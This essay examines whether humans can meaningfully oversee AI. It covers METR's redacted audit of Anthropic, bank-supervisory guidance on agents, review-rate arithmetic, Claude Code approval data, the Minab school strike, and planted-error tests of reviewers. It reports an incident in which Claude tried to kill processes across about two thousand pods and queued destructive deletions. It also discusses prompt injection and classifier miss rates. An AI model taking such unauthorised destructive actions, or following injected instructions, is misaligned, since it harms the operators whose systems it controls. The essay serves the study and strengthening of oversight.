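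*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version that Anthropic gave METR. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its estimate, but a reader who knew that the threshold was two would have found it more reassuring than the private text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR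 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, but the team neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

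Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with a clear specification, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark index gave a figure of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

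Most readers cannot check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose the fact that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It listed the subjects it could not describe, which according to Bot Mutiny included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

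His reason is not absurd, since the danger at issue is AI development going too fast. But it would justify hiding almost any evidence that a developer has found a way to speed up, which is just what the public would want to know.

### How METR does on the three conditions

METR took no money from Anthropic, but it did accept free tokens, the units developers charge for when people use their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all this, and also that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. That last incentive seems the most serious, because an evaluator needs access to do its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with companies had shaped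 the exercise, to the point of letting them leave it silently.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR had noted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also traces some of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its sharpest criticism of the company. METR's actions are fairly good evidence of its independence, since it told the public that Anthropic had chosen the less informative of two descriptions. Its headline finding is weaker evidence, because a company about to sell shares may not mind a report that its products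 are improving twice as fast.

METR's competence is harder to fault. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, consistent with its earlier criticism of the company's survey. But its team was small, and it depended on Anthropic for its information. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could only report that the check had not happened, whereas a bank that withdrew a subject midway through an examination would have to answer to its supervisor.

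Influence is the weakest of the three. METR could not delay a model, order a correction or demand a document. Gyges points out that Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR's only real power was to publish, and Anthropic's redactions limited even that. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but secrecy matters less in banking because an examiner who reads a damaging document can require the bank to act on it.

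The terms have improved, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could veto its publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusion, but a veto can influence what people write even if it is never used. In the acceleration assessment, METR could at least tell readers when something was missing.

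### Did the assessment change anything?

METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. There is little evidence that METR's findings led to this declaration in the way that validation can lead a bank to change a model.

Anthropic had written in the private report in August that it might already exceed a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, noted on 6 November that the company had said in a filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it was already moving in this direction when METR published. It had another strong reason to speak, because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its filings. But Anthropic had seen METR's text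 in order to redact it, so the assessment could have influenced even the earlier filing, and the dates alone do not show whether it did.

In the declaration, Anthropic also stopped short of accepting METR's main finding that the speed-up was probably already happening. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows either basis. Cotra concluded from the same evidence that the company had crossed the threshold.

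To judge METR's influence on the filing, examiners would ask for records that are not public. They would check whether Anthropic's managers discussed the assessment, what the managers had planned to declare before reading it, and whether the declaration changed how the company trains or releases its models.

### Proposals for outside audit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, comparing the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. By October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that signatories of a White House accord had pledged to work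 with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

These arrangements are voluntary, and Amodei has since asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would give the government influence and the evaluators access, so the effectiveness of the evaluators' challenge would depend largely on whether they could report their findings directly to the government.

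In June, Anthropic had published a more detailed framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the reports would come at least every six months, and the evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one. Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. If someone else assigns the evaluator, a developer can no longer reward a lenient one with more work.

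The shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle. Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35. If five developers each took six evaluators, METR would have almost nobody left for other work. Training more evaluators is possible, but many of the best candidates already work for the developers or could earn far more there. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would save some labour, since a second team could rerun them without spending eleven weeks on site. A law that set the same requirements for every developer would burden small ones most, although a threshold like the $30 billion one in the 2026 bank guidance could exempt them.

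The objection about secrecy can be partly answered. A developer that cannot show its evidence to the public could show it to a government agency, or to a second evaluator who reports whether the first evaluator's conclusions follow from it. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and evaluators who move between competing laboratories would carry valuable knowledge with them. Banks accept much the same risk from examiners, who may not legally disclose what they learn.

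Critics use "capture" for two worries. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On this view, leading companies ask for rules that they can afford but their rivals cannot. Gyges fears that evaluators who share friends, funders and offices with a developer will go easy on it. Exempting small developers would help with the first worry. Legislators could address the second by borrowing from rules on accountants, for example by barring evaluators from taking a job with a company they have recently assessed.

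Time may be a tighter limit than money. METR took 85 days from gaining access to publishing its findings. That would only just fit within the longest wait Amodei suggests, leaving almost no time for anyone to act on the findings.

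## Can people still intervene when AI acts at high speed and volume?

An employee who supervises an AI agent can have full authority to intervene but no practical chance to use it. The employee may have only a few seconds before the agent's next action takes effect, with thousands more to come that day. METR's evaluators, by contrast, had 85 days to reach a verdict on Anthropic. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated a checker's influence mainly as a matter of authority and standing, which suited models that a bank ran unchanged for months.

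### The parts of influence

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles routine customer requests. It refunds fees, moves payment dates, freezes stolen cards and sends letters, taking about 5,000 actions in a ten-hour day. The bank's policy lets the employee who supervises the agent stop it at any time. That permission matters only if she can see a bad action in time, can stop or undo it, and is not penalized for stopping it.

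The agent acts about once every seven seconds. If her screen updates hourly, mistakes are half an hour old, on average, before she can notice them. The screen also has to show enough for her to judge each action, since she can't tell from a line recording a $40 refund whether the bank owed the customer $40.

A button that shuts down the whole AI agent may not recall payments already sent, and it leaves customers unable to freeze stolen cards. The person overseeing the agent will therefore hesitate to press it over a few doubtful refunds. A switch that halts only refunds would give her more influence.

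The bank can usually reverse a refund, but it can't take back a letter that disclosed one customer's debts to another. Even reversible mistakes take time to repair. If the agent wrongly moves 1,500 payment dates and a clerk needs five minutes to correct each one, the repair takes 125 hours.

The penalty employees face for stopping a system is easy to overlook because policies rarely mention it. Suppose an hour's stoppage costs the bank $5,000 in overtime and complaints, while a fault that continues unnoticed costs $200,000. The bank gains from a stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 stops would be unnecessary. An employee who must explain each unnecessary stop to an annoyed manager will wait until she is nearly sure, which is far too late. JPMorgan's reviewers were under similar pressure.

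### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including agents. The framework appears in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, which takes its title from a recent executive order that renamed the technology. The term covers the systems that federal law calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes systems that are no more intelligent than a bank's staff.

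The framework partly fills the gap that the agencies left in April, when they excluded generative and agentic AI from the new model guidance. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, under "active monitoring with authority and practical ability to intervene". An employee who has a stop button but whose screen updates only once an hour would hardly meet that description, because she has the authority to intervene without the practical ability.

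Banks may set the level of human involvement according to the potential consequences of a use, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes, among other factors. These factors can conflict, since serious consequences are a reason to have a person approve each action, while high volume makes that impractical. The OCC suggests a way to resolve this in its overarching principle that controls could become more intense as the potential consequences grow. The controls it mentions include restricting the agent's autonomy as well as adding more direct oversight. For example, a bank that cannot find enough people to approve an agent's large payments can prevent the agent from making them.

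The OCC also advises against judging risk by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The framework lists independent challenge with internal audit as one of its sixteen components. The OCC places this component under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work, along with testing, documentation and vendor risks. The 2011 guidance kept challenge and audit separate and applied effective challenge to every stage of a model's life. Grouping them under assurance suits a check on whether the refund agent's controls still work in its sixth month, but is a less natural fit for the question of whether the bank should have given the agent access to payments at all. The OCC mentions more independent validation for uses with more serious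 consequences, but it also lets banks adapt the independence of their model-risk work to each use.

Validation can also go out of date. A validator's report on the refund agent that was accurate in March could be misleading by May. Sharma (2026), who manages model risk at Citigroup, argued in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, before the April revision, that periodic validation assumes a model stays the same between reviews. An adaptive system, Sharma wrote, can change materially without anyone formally redeveloping it. Sharma recommended supplementing periodic reviews with continuous monitoring and controls on the system's use.

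The OCC's framework does not bind banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC set no supervisory expectations and does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. An examiner can ask whether the refund agent's supervisor could intervene in time, but cannot fault the bank merely for departing from the text. Morrison Foerster nevertheless tells its clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider, so some banks will probably prepare for those questions. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve it, which is human-in-the-loop oversight of a single document.

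### Five thousand actions a day

If the refund agent's supervisor spent two minutes on each of its 5,000 daily actions, reviewing one day's actions would take her about 167 hours. The bank would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, so the agent would save it little.

She could check a random 2% instead. That is 100 actions, which take about 3.3 hours. Suppose ten of each day's 5,000 actions are bad. Each has a 98% chance of missing from the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.98^10, or 82%. The sample therefore contains at least one bad action on only about 18% of days. If she recognises half of the bad actions she sees, she catches at least one on about 10% of days.

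Random checks are much better at finding common faults. If a software update makes the agent get 5% of its actions wrong, the next 100 she checks will contain about five errors, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. Random checks are therefore useful for system-level challenge, because they show how often the agent goes wrong, but they give almost no protection against a rare but serious mistake.

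Ranking actions by risk can reduce the number a supervisor has to review. Suppose an automatic check flags nine of the ten bad actions and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. The supervisor then has 59 actions to review, which takes about two hours. Roughly one in seven of them is bad, compared with one in 500 before, so she has more reason to stay alert. The tenth bad action still gets through, and she won't learn what the check tends to miss unless she samples some of the actions it passed.

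The bank could also require her approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's programming interface, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate the refund agent would take 40 irreversible actions a day, and she could approve them all beforehand in 80 minutes. The bank should not rely on that percentage, though, because Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions and nearly half of them were in software engineering. Anthropic also gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so an agent that sends letters all day would take far more than 40.

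A spending limit works without anyone watching. With a cap of $100 per refund, ten bad refunds cost the bank at most $1,000. But an agent that makes the same mistake 5,000 times could still pay out $500,000, and a fraudster who learns how to trigger the mistake will keep doing it. The bank therefore also needs a cap on the daily total, perhaps a little above what the agent normally pays out in a day.

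Delaying an agent's actions gives a supervisor time to notice a pattern. If a fault starts at nine o'clock and the supervisor spots it at noon, the agent has already taken 1,500 actions. If the bank holds every refund for four hours, none of the money will have left by then, and she can cancel the bad refunds instead of asking customers to return the money. A four-hour delay would be harmful when a card is stolen, but the agent can freeze the card at once because a clerk can unfreeze it later.

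All these calculations count every action equally, which can be misleading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which large computer systems run programs. It had also queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check stopped the commands before they ran. A reviewer who sampled 2% of commands at random would have been no more likely to see these commands than one to rename a file.

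### How often do people say no to an agent?

Most of the published data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing code and running commands. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn the requests off.

In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. In the OCC's terms, they move from in the loop to on the loop.

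That is plausible, but The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but nobody intervened in 91% of turns. Many interruptions were also not about catching errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Others came from users who already had what they wanted.

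People were also less involved in harder work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of agents' actions through the programming interface had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Complex work is not always dangerous, and approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more often as tasks became more complex, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but a supervisor who relies on them will miss cases where the agent is confidently wrong.

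By August, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's individual requests for permission. When the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped checking. If five of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 995, or 99.5%. Someone who rejects 30 commands at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but an 86% chance of letting all five dangerous ones through.

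We can tell which kind of reviewer approved 97% of requests only if we know how many of the dangerous commands were among the 3% rejected. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This suggests that automation bias grows with the number of requests.

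Anthropic's automatic classifier, which blocks risky commands, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands. People stopped only six of the 116 it let through. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so adding a human approver would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

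These results warrant some caution. Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without a person. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, so a bank could not calculate how many blocked actions its staff would have to review.

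Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users mostly chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, worries less about an agent deleting the wrong file than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the check switched on. Willison called these "big claims" and would love to believe them. The 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so they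 are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. The classifier also missed 7% of a different set of artificial attacks, which the safety company Apollo Research built to find its weaknesses, even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic warns that the miss rate in ordinary use would be different, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

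Still, by June 2026 about 48% of active users of the command-line version had given up on approving commands one by one and had set standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. Each request takes several seconds of a user's time and delays their work, while a careless approval usually does no harm. Checking therefore carries a small penalty dozens or hundreds of times a day, even though no manager imposed it.

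Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, which suggests that their attention is better used on plans. A plan arrives once per task, when the user is thinking about what they want, and rejecting it wastes little work. Users may reject plans mainly because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors. But it does show that the same people who approve nearly every command are willing to say no. The refund agent's supervisor could likewise approve a rule for a whole class of refunds in the morning, leave single refunds to limits and automatic checks, and spend the rest of her time on the cases they flag. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

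### The Maven targeting system

Most of the refund agent's mistakes cost money and the bank can reverse them, but mistakes in war can kill people. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab that day and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

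A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one officer approved them all in turn, the approvals could have been little more than a formality. But if 20 teams worked in parallel, each had almost half an hour per target, and staff may have studied many of the sites before the war began. The workload was enormous, but the total doesn't show how long anyone spent examining the school.

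*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. A French technology site gives a similar account in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Both headlines present AI as the cause, but in the reported findings it is one of several.

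Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if that is true, the oversight could still have been poor. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. A system can process an old record correctly and still direct a missile at a school, which bank supervisors would recognise as a sound model with bad inputs. The same strike might have happened without AI if analysts had trusted the same record. But Erfan reports that Maven was doing work that used to take human analysts hours, and in those hours someone would have had more opportunity to look for a newer image.

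An officer who saw only the old record would have been like the loan officer who never opened the nurse's payslip. Authority to reject the target would not have helped, because nothing on the screen gave a reason to reject it. Newsweek also reports that US officials have cited ignored warnings as one of the causes. If that is right, somebody saw a danger and could not get anyone to act on it, which is a failure of influence in the older sense of standing.

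Several of the remedies that worked for refunds fail here. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would mean requiring it for every strike. Ranking targets by the risk to civilians depends on the records, and the school would have ranked low if its record still described the site's former use. Ranking by the age of the evidence would be more robust, because a simple program can flag every target whose latest image is older than a set limit without having to identify the building.

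People could also have checked every target carefully before approving it. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. A large military can find that many analysts, or it can strike fewer targets on the first day. Commanders might object that delay lets the enemy move or fire weapons, which is a serious concern for a truck-mounted missile launcher but a much weaker one for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

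The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so the public accounts still depend largely on unnamed officials. The most useful facts would be how many minutes the approving officer had, when the image on the screen was taken, and what happened to the last person who took a target off the list.

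## How could an organisation test whether its oversight works?

An organisation can check, before a disaster happens, how long its reviewers spend on a decision, what they can see, and what happens when they object. It can also measure how many errors they catch. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which an auditor could try to measure.

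In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to test oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the reviewers had training and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but the reviewers may still miss most errors. In the second, an empirical test, the auditor watches reviewers at work for a set period and counts the errors they detect and correctly override. This takes money and expertise, and the organisation may have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff change. As one compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and using empirical tests where the answers are unclear.

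### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 400 of them wrong. Two reviewers, Nadia and Tom, each check all 10,000 and override 300.

| | Nadia | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right overrides | 200 | 12 |
| Wrong overrides | 100 | 288 |
| System errors missed | 200 | 388 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 300 | 676 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 3% |
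| Override precision | 67% | 4% |

Nadia's catch rate is 50% because she corrects 200 of the 400 wrong outputs. Override precision is the share of a reviewer's overrides that were right, which is 200 out of 300 for Nadia. With no reviewer, there would have been 400 errors. Nadia's overrides reduce that total by 100, while Tom's increase it by 276. Tom would have done just as well by overriding 300 decisions at random, since 4% of all decisions were wrong. A manager who looked only at the override rate would see 3% for both.

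Banks have long kept at least some of the records needed to tell Nadia from Tom. In a 1997 bulletin, the OCC told banks that use credit scores to review reports on how their overrides had performed. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its examination manual for credit-card lending, tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that managers read the reports, and determine whether overrides have affected loan quality. The OCC (2026) has since rescinded its 1997 bulletin, along with the 2011 guidance.

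In *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It also asks for a test plan that sets out the sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error rate.

### When is an override worth making?

Tom's overrides do more harm than good if both kinds of error are equally bad, but they might be worthwhile if a missed error were a catastrophe and a wrong override a minor nuisance. Let *m* be the harm from missing an error and *f* the harm from a wrong override. If a share *p* of the overrides are right, each override prevents *pm* of harm on average and causes (1 − *p*)*f*. Overriding therefore helps only if *p* is greater than *f*/(*f* + *m*).

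When the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, but in lending they differ widely. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank €5,000 and turning away a good customer costs it €500 in lost profit. An officer who turns an approval into a rejection needs to be right only 9% of the time (500/5,500), while one who turns a rejection into an approval needs to be right 91% of the time. A single target for all overrides would not suit this bank.

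The thresholds also depend on whose costs the bank counts. If it adds €2,000 for the harm to an applicant it wrongly rejects, the threshold for approving someone against the system's advice falls from 91% to 67%. Officers could then help many more applicants like the nurse without breaking the rule.

Overall precision can be high even when one kind of override is usually wrong. Suppose 200 of Nadia's overrides concerned mistyped incomes, and she was right about 190, while the other 100 were hunches, and she was right about ten. Her overall precision is 67%, which is above a threshold of 50%. But if she gave up the hunches, the final decisions would contain 220 errors instead of 300. The organisation should therefore calculate precision separately for each reason. It should also compare groups of applicants, because the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that inconsistent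 overrides can result in unlawful discrimination.

Similar arithmetic can show whether a check is worth the time. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked figures that another AI had extracted from companies' financial statements. Looking up a line took three minutes, and letting an error through wasted ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). With partial checks, the reviewer caught only 32% of the planted errors after one look-up and 48% after three.

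### What the records leave out

Calculating Nadia's catch rate requires knowing which 400 decisions were wrong. Repayment records help only with applicants the lender approved, and even then, borrowers sometimes default on sound loans. Lending to rejected applicants just to improve a credit-scoring model would cost too much, so model builders estimate how those applicants would have behaved, a practice the FDIC calls reject inferencing. An auditor who uses these estimates to judge reviewers also relies on the assumptions behind them.

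A panel of experienced staff could decide a sample of cases again, with more time and without knowing what the system or the reviewer had decided. This works fairly well for overrides, because there are few of them, but it is an inefficient way to look for missed errors. Nadia let 9,700 decisions stand, and 200 of them were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about ten errors.

An organisation also cannot tell from records alone whether a very low override rate reflects a good system or a passive reviewer. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view at the time that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Checking for evidence of that assessment helps to distinguish passive reviewers from those who agree because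 the system is good.

Some reviewers check only one kind of output carefully. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a hiring manager rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates with low automated scores but properly considers the scores and responses of successful candidates. An auditor should therefore measure how often reviewers catch wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

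### Planting known errors

An organisation can avoid most of the uncertainty about which outputs are wrong by creating the errors itself. It takes past cases whose right answer it knows, changes something in each so that the output is wrong, and mixes the cases into the reviewers' normal work. For the lending system, it might enter a monthly income as a yearly one, as the clerk did with the nurse. Somebody outside the team keeps the list of planted cases, and the software stops any that get through before they affect a customer. The organisation can then work out the catch rate by counting how many of the planted cases the reviewers caught.

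Airports have for years tested whether security officers notice threats in X-ray images. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these false threats, which 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more of the false threats were also more likely to find the real items, so the false threats measure a relevant skill.

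The airport results also show the method's main weakness, which is that people will probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. Officers found real items in 79% of the covert tests, but they scored higher on the false threats.

Planting errors to test AI oversight is mostly a proposal so far. Researchers do it in experiments, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and the ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, proposes that AI developers plant flaws in the work of their internal agents and report how many get past both the automatic monitors and the staff. It cites the use of similar tests in airport screening and in clinical laboratories, where staff must analyse samples whose results the regulator knows but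 the laboratory does not. Developers have let outsiders test their monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

Planted errors measure the catch rate, but the organisation also has to check real overrides to measure precision, the share that were correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods on an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published papers. People examined 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers to see how many were real. The researchers also inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and counted how many the checker found.

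### Sensitivity and caution

Two reviewers with different catch rates may be equally good at recognising errors, with one simply more willing to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating ability from willingness to object with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. In this theory, a reviewer sees signs of an error, which are usually stronger when there is one, and objects when they seem strong enough. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily the reviewer objects. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple measures of accuracy often fail to separate the two.

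To separate them, an auditor needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. A common measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Nadia catches 50% of the errors and overrides about 1% of the 9,600 correct outputs, which gives a *d′* of 2.3. Tom overrides 3% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the correct ones, so his *d′* is zero, which means he cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

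Nadia and Tom also need different remedies. If Nadia's manager asked her to object more readily, she might catch 75% of the errors without any change in her sensitivity, but she would also override about 490 correct outputs. The final decisions would contain 590 errors, almost twice as many as before. That would still be an improvement if a missed error did five times as much harm as a wrong override. Tom needs better information, more training or a different job, because changing how often he objects would not help.

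When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can lead reviewers to create more errors than they correct. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after falsifying some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the sound ratings. At those rates, a reviewer of the 10,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong, would correct 176 errors and create 960 if they overturned every decision they doubted. The experts seldom changed their own rating after spotting a planted error, so an auditor should count corrections as well as doubts.

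The theory also covers unfair outputs, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, there is no agreed answer to count errors against.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. That is 75%, but another 60 might have given a different result. The true catch rate is probably between about 63% and 84% (a 95% confidence interval). Planting four times as many errors would roughly halve the width of that range. If reviewers caught 180 of 240, it would be 69% to 80%.

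The numbers are much less informative about individuals. If six reviewers share the 60 errors, each sees ten, and someone who catches eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 false threats per officer for a minimally reliable comparison. They recommend a higher standard before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took an average of 214 per officer. A small organisation can therefore test its team, but should be cautious about punishing a person for a bad score.

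### When staff recognise or game the test

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors of graded severity, and almost all of them caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A manager could therefore raise the score by planting blatant errors. To prevent this, the people who choose the errors should work for neither the reviewers' manager nor the system's owner, and they should publish examples of the errors after the test.

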